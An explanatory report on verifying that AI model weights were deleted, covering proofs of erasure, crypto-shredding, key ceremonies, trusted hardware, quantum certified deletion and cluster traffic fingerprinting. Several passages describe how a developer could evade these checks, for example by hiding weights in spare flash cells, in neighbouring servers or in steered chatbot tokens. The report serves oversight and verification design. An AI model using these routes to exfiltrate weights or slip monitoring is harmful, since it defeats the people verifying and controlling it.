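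For the server, Amodo used Bursuc and colleagues' graphs with 32-byte labels. The main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI work, used different hash functions, each chosen to suit the chip. This also makes it harder for a cheat to use idle GPUs to recompute the labels in main memory, or an idle main processor to recompute those in GPU memory.

Most of the time goes into labels that the machine doesn't keep. The verifier can use only robust labels, those that take at least γ hashes to recompute, and to reach them the machine has to compute a great many others, which Amodo calls scaffolding. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion robust labels. If they all belong to one graph, the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion labels in total, or 2,084 for every one it keeps. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, the time is

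t = (9.1 × 10^12) / (40.9 × 10^6) ≈ 222,000 seconds

which is between 61 and 62 hours.

A single graph of that size is far more robust than it needs to be. Its γ is in the billions, whereas a cheat has very little time to compute anything. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which gives

q = 40.9 × 10^6 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

In these graphs γ has to be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. Amodo therefore divided the memory into chunks of at least 65,536 labels, about two megabytes, and gave each chunk its own graph. Bursuc and colleagues had proved that separate graphs with the same γ are as robust together as each is alone, so dividing the memory doesn't weaken the test as long as q < γ.

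With smaller graphs, the machine computes about 550 labels for each one it keeps, instead of roughly 2,100, according to the formula of Bursuc and colleagues. That alone would reduce the 61 hours to about 16. Most of the remaining speedup presumably comes from processing many chunks at once, on 32 processor threads and on the GPUs.

Amodo then used its H200 server results to estimate the time for a GB200 compute tray, one of the shelves in a rack of newer Nvidia hardware. Filling the tray's volatile memory (the working memory of its chips) would take an estimated 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. Amodo has not measured this on a GB200. The estimate replaces earlier figures that did not fully account for the requirement that only robust labels count.

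The security margin is fairly thin, since 65,536 is only 1.6 times 40,900. A cheater whose processor hashed 1.6 times as fast could recompute a missing label in time, so the verifier has to know what hardware is in the machine. Shortening the deadline to a tenth of a millisecond would raise the margin to 16. This looks feasible, since looking up a value in memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds.

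Amodo also considered sending random data over the network, but rejected it because a rack's 500 terabytes would take two to three hours over a typical link of 400 gigabits per second. That objection seems weak for a single tray, because the same link could fill its 1.7 terabytes or so of volatile memory in about half a minute. If the verifier can put its own equipment next to each tray, sending the data may be faster, and also safer given the gap in the proof for graphs.

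### Disks take longer

Disks matter more than volatile memory when verifying deletion. An on-site inspector can clear a server's volatile memory by cutting the power, but disks keep their contents without power, and the developer's master files are on disks.

Amodo filled a one-terabyte solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The drive wrote at that speed for about 12 GiB, then slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes per second, because drives of this type have a small fast area and are much slower elsewhere. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Amodo estimates that filling 15 terabytes of disk on a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

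That estimate extrapolates from one drive and assumes that the machine writes to its disks one after another. If it can fill several drives at once, the wait would be proportionally shorter. Drives that actually sustained 4,000 megabytes per second would store 15 terabytes in just over an hour, even if written one at a time. Amodo plans to study parallel writing next. Even a full day would be tolerable for a one-off deletion, but not for routine checks that interrupt a working data centre.

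A full drive may still have room to hide a model in its spare flash cells. These often amount to at least 7 percent of the drive's capacity, which is about one terabyte on a 15-terabyte drive. An ordinary user couldn't store a file there, but a government that rewrote the drive's internal software might be able to. If inspectors doubt a drive, they can shred it, which takes minutes and costs much less than shredding the GPUs.

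### Leftover memory and neighbouring machines

Some memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the erasure program, the operating system and the drivers. Amodo expects to keep this below 1 GiB in total, though it still has work to do on the GPU drivers. One GiB is about 0.1% of a one-terabyte model and less than 1% of the compressed copy, so nobody could run a model from what was left on one server.

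The leftover memory would add up across a data centre. About 930 servers with 1 GiB each could together hold the full model, and 135 could hold the compressed copy. The erasure software takes up part of that space, but a verifier of a large site should still calculate the total. Switching off all the servers at the same time after the test would clear anything left in volatile memory.

The verifier also has to test all the memory and disks at the same time. If the developer wiped one disk and then the next, it could move the model to the first disk before wiping the second. It could also keep the model in a tray's 1.7 terabytes of volatile memory while the verifier tested the disks, so that memory must be filled too, even though cutting the power would clear it later. Within one machine, Amodo proposes filling all the memory and disks before the first challenge and then picking locations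 from all of them at random.

It is harder to rule out help from other machines, because AI servers have very fast connections to one another. One server can read another's memory directly, without involving the other's main processor. An untested server could hold the random data while the tested one kept the model. The safest approach is to disconnect the servers under test from all others, or to test every connected server at once.

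Timing could in principle replace disconnection. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calls any timed question about what a machine is storing a "memory challenge". A verifier can use one to check that data is present, such as the weights a developer has declared, or that random data has left no free space. Cankaya estimates that reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while a round trip to another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, response times would vary little enough for a verifier to tell the two apart. But as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this over a network. Most existing methods of this kind need a measuring device very close to the memory, and installing one for every server would be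 expensive.

Amodo's assumed deadline of one millisecond stops a cheat from recomputing labels, but it is far too long to stop a fetch from a neighbouring server, which takes about two microseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so even an accomplice 100 kilometres away could almost answer in time. A verifier that used this deadline would also have to unplug the machine's network cables.

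Network switches have their own memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. A switch normally holds much less than a model, but a large site has many switches, and they are already connected to everything else. Amodo also hasn't reported wiping a whole rack, which would require many trays to fill up and respond together.

If a server passes a well-run test, the verifier can conclude, with a small and calculable chance of error, that the server memory it knew about held the verifier's data and no usable copy of the model at the time of the challenges. The verifier learns nothing about what the server held before. The result holds only until someone reconnects the server, because a copy stored elsewhere could then be loaded onto it within minutes.

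## Can destroying an encryption key destroy every copy?

A verifier can test only the machines it can find, and 14 copies of the imaginary model do not appear in any record the developer can consult. If the developer encrypts every copy and later destroys the key, all the copies become unreadable at once, including any that nobody can find. Engineers call this crypto-shredding.

### Two keys and a sealed box

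The storage system first generates a random data key, usually 256 bits long, and uses it to encrypt the weights. The result, called ciphertext, is as large as the original file and looks like random noise. The same data key turns the ciphertext back into weights.

Anyone who copied both the data key and the ciphertext could read the model, so the system encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key, and stores only this "wrapped" version beside the ciphertext. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and uses them internally. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the module, which unwraps it and returns the data key. The server then decrypts the weights into its own memory.

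To shred the model, the operator has the module erase the master key. Every backup still contains the ciphertext and the wrapped data key, but nobody can unwrap that key, so backups that a cloud provider might keep for another six months become useless at once. The operator also has to switch off any servers running the model, which hold the data key and the decrypted weights in memory.

A master key that protects many files is awkward to destroy when only one of them needs to be deleted. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) describes storage devices that can encrypt each file with its own key, which they get from a separate key manager and lose when the power goes off. A developer could likewise give each model its own master key, so that destroying one key leaves the other models usable.

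Crypto-shredding means destroying a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights, and thoroughly overwriting 32 bytes takes almost no time. But the key is only 64 characters when written out, so an engineer could copy it onto a card or read it over the phone in a minute. Network monitoring that would detect a terabyte leaving the building would miss it. A thief would also need the ciphertext, but the developer has spread that over hundreds of machines and may no longer guard it closely. The verifier therefore has to account for every copy of the keys and every copy of the weights that anyone ever saved unencrypted.

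### NIST's conditions

NIST calls this method cryptographic erase and accepts it for sensitive data. The current rules are in Revision 2 of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), who wrote the revision, set out detailed conditions for using it in a public draft that July.

Their first condition is that an organisation should not rely on cryptographic erase if it stored sensitive data on a device and then turned on encryption without wiping the device first. The same applies if nobody knows whether this happened. A developer that trained a model in the ordinary way and encrypted the weights afterwards would not meet this condition on many of its machines.

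The organisation also has to know where the keys are and erase every copy. A backup key, or one a third party holds in escrow, could unlock the data later. If backup or escrowed keys exist, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting cryptographic erase unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where those copies were kept. They are also wary of encryption that runs purely in software, because it often leaves keys in the file system, where other programs can read them.

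The encryption must also be strong. Without the key, the data is only as hard to read as the weaker of the key and the encryption algorithm allows, and the key wrapping should be about as strong as the rest. According to BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, the final version sets a minimum strength of 128 bits, so an attacker would need around 2^128 steps. The final version also asks organisations to document each erasure, including how they handled the keys.

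Cryptographic erase is harder to check than overwriting because the ciphertext on the drive is the same before and after. An inspector can only examine the system's design and watch the command run. Even the device's own report may be misleading. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample statement that a drive maker might publish about an imaginary drive. If that drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that location, then reports success if everything else worked, even if the rewrite failed.

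NIST wrote these guidelines for organisations that want to keep strangers from reading their data. Such an organisation has no reason to secretly keep a spare key, but a developer under a deletion order might.

### Splitting the key

Splitting the master key into shares limits what a single person can do. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people each hold a share, and any three of them can rebuild the key.

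The standard method hides the key in a random curve. As a small example, let the key be the number 12, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The person dealing the shares picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 12 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17)

The five shares are f(1) to f(5), which come to 2, 15, 0, 8 and 5. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so the first three holders can find its value at zero, which is the key:

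3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 6 − 45 + 0 = −39 = 12 (mod 17)

The first two holders alone can work out only that the key is 12 + f(3). Since f(3) could be any whole number from 0 to 16, every possible key remains equally likely. Real systems use the same method with numbers of about 256 bits.

If two of the five holders destroy their shares, the other three can still rebuild the key, but if three destroy theirs, the remaining two cannot. In general, ending access to a key split under a k-of-n scheme requires destroying n − k + 1 shares. This assumes that nobody copied a share beforehand and that no device still has the whole key.

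A verifier that holds one share of five gains very little, because any three of the other holders can do without it. It would need three shares to be sure of ending access. The alternative is a scheme that requires every share. With two holders, for example, the master key can be

K = s₁ ⊕ s₂

where s₁ is the developer's share, s₂ is the verifier's, and ⊕ compares them bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the verifier chose s₂ at random, then without it all 2^256 keys are equally likely. The verifier can destroy s₂ and know that the developer cannot rebuild the key, without having to trust the developer's witnesses.

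The verifier should pick s₂ with its own equipment. If the developer controlled how the whole key was generated, it could use a formula whose output looks random, then run the formula again after the deletion to recover the key. The verifier must also enter its share directly into sealed hardware, and neither the assembled keys nor the decrypted weights may ever leave that hardware. If the developer has saved the weights unencrypted even once, it can still use them after s₂ is destroyed.

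Developers may resist this arrangement because it makes them depend on the verifier. If the verifier loses its share of the key in a fire, the model is lost too, and if it withholds the share, it can stop the developer from restarting its servers. Rival states using this arrangement would each give the other a veto over their most valuable models. They could keep a backup of the verifier's share in a third country, but then the verifier would have to trust that country to destroy the backup too.

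### How the internet's root key was destroyed

A well-documented case of key destruction comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check the answers, and the chain of signatures starts with one root key. Anyone with a secret copy of the current root key could help forge those answers, so IANA, which manages the key, handles it only in scripted ceremonies.

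The DNS root zone's signing key is held in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in Virginia and California. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the modules as being in locked safes inside locked rooms. Each site has seven "crypto officers" from outside the organisation, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module. The officers' smartcards all have the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on controlling access to the cards.

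IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key. On its older modules, a second key encrypts these backups, much as a master key would for a model. Seven other volunteers hold shares of this second key, and any five of them can rebuild it. Destroying three shares would prevent the volunteers from rebuilding the key, but IANA would still have access because the modules contain the whole key. A developer that kept a working HSM and used shares only as a backup would also still have access after the shares were destroyed.

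In 2019 IANA destroyed the root key it had used since 2010. It had revoked the key that January, and some people on a technical mailing list suggested keeping it in case computers that had been offline for years needed it to catch up. Prangnell (2019), in *Retention of the 2010 KSK*, explained that IANA would go ahead with the deletion because nobody had given a strong indication of how the key would be used. IANA deleted the key in Virginia on May 16 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 37*, 2019) and in California on August 14. The key therefore still existed for 90 days after the first deletion.

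IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the steps for such a deletion. Staff activate the module, delete the key and check that the module no longer has it. If necessary, they make new backups that contain only the current keys. They then destroy the old backups and deactivate the module. At least nine people with assigned roles must take part. IANA couldn't simply destroy the key that encrypted the backups, because that key also protected the current root key.

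IANA also destroyed old modules at both 2019 ceremonies, having first done so at a February 2018 ceremony. Carlos Martínez, one of the crypto officers, said in LACNIC's *A Ceremony Unlike Others* (2018) that the aim was to stop anyone who got hold of the device from recovering the key. IANA destroyed two more modules in April 2026, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026).

Outsiders can follow these ceremonies in unusual detail. IANA streams them, and according to IANA (2020), external witnesses watch every step and can interrupt if something worries them. For the August 2019 deletion, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 38* (2019) includes footage from three cameras, the logs of the signing computer and the module, the annotated script and a certificate of destruction.

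Witnesses could see the officers insert their cards, read the module's responses on a screen and watch staff destroy the hardware. They could not see inside the chip, and nobody in the room in 2019 could see whether someone had copied the key in 2010. Confidence that nobody had copied it depends on earlier records. IANA had kept the key in controlled facilities and documented its use from the beginning. Under the current policy, if IANA loses track of a new key's backup in transit, it must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use. The design of the old modules also helped, because they had no function for moving the private key to another manufacturer's device, according to an April 2023 IANA notice reposted in *DNS security and key ceremonies*.

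The motives in this case also differ from those under a deletion order. A revoked root key is worth almost nothing, and its holders wanted it gone. The key to a frontier model may unlock weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. The developer may also have used those weights for months before anyone considered holding a ceremony.

### Burning the Zcash computers

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom. To launch it in 2016, its founders had to generate a set of public numbers, a process that also produced a secret that would let anyone who held it counterfeit unlimited coins. They called the secret "toxic waste" and wanted to make sure nobody ever had it.

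Six participants each generated their own part of the secret on a separate computer. They combined only the public halves, so the whole secret never existed in one place. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that if even one participant successfully deleted their part, nobody could reconstruct the secret. In the terms used above, this was a 6-of-6 scheme, so a participant who trusted nobody else could still rely on their own deletion.

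Several participants made a show of destroying their computers. Fortune (2017) describes Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's founder, and his brother cutting one up with an angle grinder and throwing the pieces into a fire pit, although switching it off should have been enough. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, burned his computer with a propane torch in front of cameras while wearing a gas mask, according to CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*. The sixth participant was known by a false name until Fortune (2022) reported that he was Edward Snowden.

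Witnesses could see the computers burn, but they couldn't tell whether a copy had already left them. Todd pointed out that even if the six participants hadn't conspired, an attacker could have compromised all of them and obtained the secret. They were in different places but depended on common software, and one flaw in it might have exposed every part of the secret. Todd was still critical three years later, when he gave a talk titled *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*.

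The Zcash participants had a large advantage over an AI developer because nobody needed their secret after the ceremony. They could destroy it on the day they made it. A developer needs the key to its model whenever a server starts, perhaps for years, and each use gives someone a chance to copy the key.

### Keeping the weights sealed while they run

Crypto-shredding works only if the weights stay encrypted everywhere outside sealed hardware for the model's whole life. A chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so usually every server running it holds a readable copy that is available to whoever controls the server.

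A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, is meant to close this gap. It hides data from the machine's owner, administrators and operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. With TEEs, an HSM or key server could release the data key only to approved programs, which would decrypt the weights inside the sealed area.

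In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that specialises in this technology, published a draft standard of this kind called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The developer distributes the weights in encrypted form with a signed list of conditions. A server that wants to run the model asks a key broker for a one-time challenge and returns an attestation tied to it. The broker releases the model's key only if the attestation meets the conditions, and encrypts the key so that only that server's sealed program can read it.

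The standard could make a deletion much easier to check. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that servers must renew their permission regularly, and that a server whose permission lapses must stop serving the model and wipe its key. After a deletion order, the broker could refuse all renewals and then destroy the master key. The broker's logs, if well kept, would also show which machines had ever received the model's key.

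The evidence that this works on real hardware is limited so far. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on Intel and AMD servers, but the public demonstration runs in an ordinary program with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic, but not a GPU's cryptographic evidence. Siddique cautions that a software record of wiping a key does not prove that the key has left the machine's memory. A verifier could address this by cutting the power.

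An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. Siddique notes that an approved program with an export function can still export the weights. The verifier would therefore have to review the code as well as the attestation.

A larger problem is that OPAQUE designed the standard to protect developers from their customers, whereas a deletion order has to guard against the developer. The developer usually has readable weights long before it writes a manifest. To meet the condition, it would have to train the model inside sealed hardware and encrypt every checkpoint with a key that its own staff could not extract. Researchers often open checkpoints to study or modify them, so this would greatly change how they work.

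Sealed hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a small circuit board, costing less than 50 euros, that fits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to alter the signals between the two and reach data that Intel's and AMD's protections were supposed to seal off. The attack requires access to the server's motherboard but leaves no trace. Software updates can't easily fix the weakness because it is in how the chips encrypt memory.

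The need for physical access gives some protection against a remote hacker but almost none against the server's owner. The developer could install such a board, extract what it wanted and remove the board before inspectors arrived. The published attack targets the main processor, not the GPUs that do most of the AI work, but it might expose a key or weights passing through the processor's memory. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also trick a broker into sending the model's key to a fake TEE because, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has stolen its key.

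Inspectors could make this harder by checking the servers before their first use and keeping them under seal, as IANA does with its modules. That may be practical for a few machines in a safe, but it would probably be harder for the 1,200 servers on which the imaginary developer and its partners run the model, where technicians replace parts all the time.

### Ciphertext that somebody keeps

Even if the developer destroys every copy of the key, the ciphertext remains, and someone may keep it, hoping to decrypt it later. The risk depends mainly on how the developer wrapped the data key.

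A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If the key is 256 random bits, the only known general attack is to try keys until one works. A large quantum computer could shorten that search from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which would still take more than ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second. If the developer used properly generated symmetric keys for both the weights and the wrapping, the retained ciphertext is probably safe.

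Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anyone may know, to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. Some systems wrap data keys this way so that a server can encrypt files without being able to read them. But the two keys are mathematically related. In RSA, a common scheme, anyone who can factor a large number in the public key can work out the private key. Destroying the private key therefore removes only the stored copy. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key again from the public key, then unwrap the data key and decrypt the weights.

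IANA accepts a limited version of this risk. It chose 2,048-bit RSA keys for the root because it expected to use each one for about five years. A signing key loses its value once IANA revokes it, but a key that protects a model has to stay secure for as long as the model would be dangerous. RSA at that length is normally rated at 112 bits of strength, below the 128-bit minimum that BitRaser reports for cryptographic erase.

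A developer that uses only symmetric wrapping in storage may still use public keys to send the data key to its servers. In the Weight Custody Manifest, the broker does this when it encrypts the model's key for a particular TEE. Someone who recorded that exchange and kept the ciphertext could attack the recording years later if the scheme that protected it turned out to be weak. Ordinary ciphertext can be copied without trace, unlike the data in quantum schemes for certified deletion. A verifier should therefore ask how the data key was protected every time it was stored or sent, and have the developer delete the ciphertext as well as the key.

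## Can anything prove that no copy exists elsewhere?

Destroying a key or wiping a server does not affect a readable copy that someone made earlier. Even a clever test cannot rule out such a copy, because a company that has hidden one can give exactly the same answers as a company that has not.

### Two companies with the same answers

Suppose two companies train the same model on identical servers. Company A keeps only one copy, on its servers. Company B also keeps one on its servers, but last month it locked a drive containing a second copy in a safe in another city. A verifier now asks each company to prove that it has deleted the model. The proof can be as elaborate as the verifier likes, with many rounds of unpredictable questions and a test of every server.

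Suppose Company A deletes every copy of its model's weights, while Company B deletes the copy on its servers but keeps another on a drive in a safe. Company B can run the same programs as Company A and give the same answers, so the verifier receives the same messages from both. It therefore accepts both companies' proofs with the same probability, and a test that nearly always clears Company A will nearly always clear Company B too.

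Passing the test therefore shouldn't change the verifier's mind about a hidden copy. If it thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance of one, the chance after a pass is

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8a) = 0.2

Cryptographers regard it as obvious that giving up a digital file doesn't prove that no copy exists. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted file to a locked safe. Returning the safe proves that the person who had it can't open it later, but someone who returns a digital file may have kept a copy that works just as well. A proof of secure erasure solves this problem only for a machine whose entire memory the verifier knows about, so it can't rule out a copy on a separate drive in another city.

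The argument assumes that the weights are ordinary data, which anyone can copy without changing the original, unlike data held in quantum particles. It also assumes that Company B made its copy before the verifier was watching. A verifier that had recorded everything leaving the building since before training began might have detected the copy. Finally, the argument assumes that all the evidence comes from the company and the machines it presents. Evidence from outside the test might still reveal the copy, for example if an employee who knows about the safe talks or the police search it.

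### The quantum exception

A single photon can carry one bit in its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. The sender can use a straight encoding, in which vertical means 0 and horizontal means 1, or a diagonal encoding, in which the two diagonals mean 0 and 1. Whoever measures the photon gets the correct bit if they choose the sender's encoding, but otherwise they get a random bit and destroy the original. Quantum physics also rules out copying a photon in an unknown state, so the holder can't make a spare and try both encodings.

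Broadbent and Islam used this to design certified deletion, a form of encryption that lets the holder of the encrypted data prove that it has given up any chance of reading the data. Suppose, for example, that the sender transmits 40 photons. Twenty carry random bits in the straight encoding, and these bits hide the message. The other 20 carry random check bits in the diagonal encoding. The sender keeps a list of which photons are which.

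To delete the message, the holder measures all 40 photons diagonally and sends back the results. The 20 check bits come out right, and the sender confirms them against its list. The measurement destroys the bits that hid the message, so the holder can't recover the message even if it gets the list later.

A holder that wanted to read the message would instead measure all 40 photons in the straight encoding. At each check position it would get a random result, so it would have to guess the check bit and would be right half the time. Its chance of passing all 20 checks is

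(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. A subtler cheat could set its measurement halfway between the two encodings, which gives the right bit about 85 percent of the time for either one.

| How the holder measures the photons | Chance of getting each message bit right | Chance of passing 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonally, as the sender asked | 50% (a guess) | 100% |
| Straight, to read the message | 100% | 0.0001% |
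| Halfway between | 85% | 4% |

Four percent is too high for a real system, but more checks reduce it quickly. With 200 check positions, the halfway cheat would pass about twice in 100 trillion attempts. The full scheme also hashes the message-hiding bits into a shorter string and uses that to hide the message, so a holder that knows some of the bits learns almost nothing about the message. Without this kind of protection, a holder can gain from peeking at a few bits. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf designed a similar protocol for data stored on a remote server and found it vulnerable to such attacks (*Proving Erasure*, 2019). Broadbent and Islam's proof covers every possible cheating strategy, even with unlimited computing power, and allows for some noise in the equipment.

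The sender must keep the list secret until the proof of deletion arrives. A holder with both the photons and the list could measure each photon the right way, read the message and still return correct check bits.

### Later schemes and a laboratory test

The original scheme needs a fresh secret key for every message. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) extends it to public-key encryption and describes a version in which the sender needs no quantum equipment. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (Poremba, 2022) adds certified deletion to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

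Public-key schemes depend on mathematical problems that someone may one day solve. With the scheme in Bartusek and Khurana's *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022), a solution found after the deletion would not help anyone recover the message, because a valid certificate means that even unlimited computing power could not recover it. Before the deletion, the message is only as safe as the encryption. Dey and Safavi-Naini's *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) avoids public-key problems by having the two parties start with related secret strings.

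Most of these schemes need many quantum particles per bit. According to *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), earlier schemes that met the usual security definition without idealised assumptions needed more particles per bit as the security level rose. At ordinary levels that could mean a hundred or more. The paper's own schemes need close to one per bit for long messages under public-key and several other kinds of encryption, and about four for some more complex tasks. One of those tasks is software leasing, in which a user runs a program and later proves that they have given it up. This is close to what a verifier of AI deletion would want, but the model would have to run on a quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

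Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023) reported the first laboratory demonstration in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*. They sent single photons from one optical set-up to another, storing bits in the twist of the light instead of its polarisation. In the two-state version, 0.96 percent of the bits came out wrong, well below the 11 percent at which the scheme stops working. About 1,000 photons per second got through, so sending a terabyte would take around 250 years, even at one photon per bit, while a 256-bit key with its checks would take seconds.

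The receiver in this experiment had no quantum memory, a device that stores photons without measuring them, so it had to decide whether to read or delete each photon as it arrived. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest that, within this limit, a sender could keep transmitting a key or software licence, and the receiver could keep certifying that it had deleted each transmission until it wanted to use the key or licence.

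### Weights that already exist, and keys nobody has read

None of this can certify the deletion of a model that already exists, because training produces weights as ordinary digital data. A developer could encode the weights in photons and prove that it had destroyed the photons, but it could still have the original file.

The scheme also gives the two parties the wrong roles for a deletion order. It lets the sender of the data check that the receiver has deleted it, and the receiver can prove this only if it has never read the data. A developer ordered to delete a model made the weights itself and has been running them for months.

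Certified deletion could be more useful for a key that nobody has used. For example, it could let the verifier back up its share of a model's master key without trusting a custodian to destroy the backup later. Bartusek and Khurana's method for dividing a secret between two parties could help. One custodian would hold the photons and the other the list of encodings. If the first returned a valid certificate of deletion, the verifier would know that the two could no longer recover the share, even together.

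The verifier would still have to trust the custodians not to combine what they held before the deletion, but it wouldn't have to worry about what they did afterwards. The custodians would also need a quantum memory that lasted for years, or the verifier would have to resend the share repeatedly, as Hufnagel and colleagues suggest.

### Recording everything that leaves

Without quantum hardware, the verifier's best chance is to start monitoring before training begins. If a model is trained inside one building, any copy elsewhere must have left over a network cable or been carried out on a storage device. A verifier that had recorded all the network traffic since before training could search those records for the copy.

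*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how two rival states might fingerprint all the data entering and leaving an AI cluster. The method is meant to stop a data centre from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but stolen or hidden weights would have to leave by the same wires.

The verifier places a tap, a device that copies the passing signal, on every cable between the AI cluster and the outside world. The tap groups the data into blocks and computes a hash of each one. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the data. A hash reveals almost nothing about a large block, but it prevents the developer from later passing off different data as that block, because nobody can find other data with the same hash.

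Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The developer enters the data into a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hashes, rerun the work that supposedly produced it, and report to the verifier only whether it passed. If a block of data is supposed to contain a chatbot's answer, for example, the facility runs the declared model on the same question and compares the results.

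Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the developer a copy of everything the tap transmits, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking the developer's secrets along with them.

### Finding one copy in a year of traffic

If a fraction p of the blocks is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, it finds at least one false block with probability

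1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a verifier who makes 3,200 random checks has a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one. That chance does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes random checks attractive for monitoring how a country uses its chips.

Random checks are much less effective at finding a single copy. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving chatbots at full capacity could send out as much as 1.26 million terabytes a year. A tenth of a percent of that is more than 1,200 copies of the imaginary one-terabyte model. If the developer disguised one copy as chatbot answers, 3,200 random checks would have about a one in 400 chance of finding any part of it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take nearly 3.8 million checks.

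The estimate assumes very wasteful packaging that uses about 200 bytes for each token (a word or part of one). Cankaya and colleagues say better packaging could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude. At a hundredth of the volume, the verifier would need about 38,000 checks. It could also check every block the developer had labelled as a file transfer and use random checks only for the rest.

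### Messages hidden in ordinary traffic

A developer could also hide data in traffic that passes every check. For example, when a server opens a connection, it picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, and that choice could carry nearly 15 bits. The gaps between packets could carry more.

Cankaya and colleagues therefore add a gateway device on the cables to remove these choices. It replaces port numbers and similar fields with random ones. The developer and the verifier generate the random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can use the result to send a message. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

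The gateway can't remove data hidden in the chatbot's answers. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a developer could steer those choices to spell out the weights. Rerunning the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this, but small rounding differences between computers leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. On 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to

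200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. A copy compressed to 144 gigabytes would take eight hours. The imaginary developer and its partners, with about 9,600 chips, would need around seven weeks for the full model or one week for the compressed copy.

Those are worst cases, in which every chip is busy and the developer controls every answer. Someone outside would also have to collect the answers and piece the weights together. Exact reruns could prevent most of this leakage, and some software already produces identical results under fixed conditions. Cankaya and colleagues consider data hidden in answers by far the largest remaining leak until exact reruns are routine.

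Leaks through other physical routes matter less because a model is so large. In a working paper on the wider system, Cankaya expects that filters and jamming could keep leaks through radio and power-line signals below about a thousand bits per second. At that rate, even the compressed copy would take more than 36 years to leak.

### A fingerprint for every checkpoint

Cankaya also gives an example of a treaty rule that would require developers to commit to every checkpoint, and to the training data used between checkpoints, by sending a hash of each file to at least one independent body. The developers would keep the files.

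For the imaginary model, the body would have 540 dated hashes. If a government later ordered the model destroyed, the developer couldn't hand over an altered or weaker file and call it the final version, because the hash wouldn't match. It also couldn't quietly leave out a checkpoint from the last week. The list is short enough for the verifier to check every entry.

The hashes would show that each checkpoint had existed, but not how many copies there were or what became of them. The developer deleted 520 of the 540 checkpoints during or after training, but the verifier would have only the developer's word for that unless someone had witnessed the deletions.

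The rule works only if the developer reports every checkpoint, which is hard to check from outside. Training moves far more data between chips than answering questions does. Cankaya expects that a verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit, or tap its internal links and probably record only random samples. An unreported checkpoint could go unnoticed inside the cluster, though it would still have to get past the taps at the edge to leave by wire.

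### What the records could and couldn't show

Good traffic records would help most with the copies that the developer sent out openly. They would show the date and size of each delivery to the developer's four cloud regions and to the government customer, even if no one at the company remembered it. To follow the copies beyond those sites, the verifier would need taps there too, and the government customer might be the least likely to allow them on its disconnected network.

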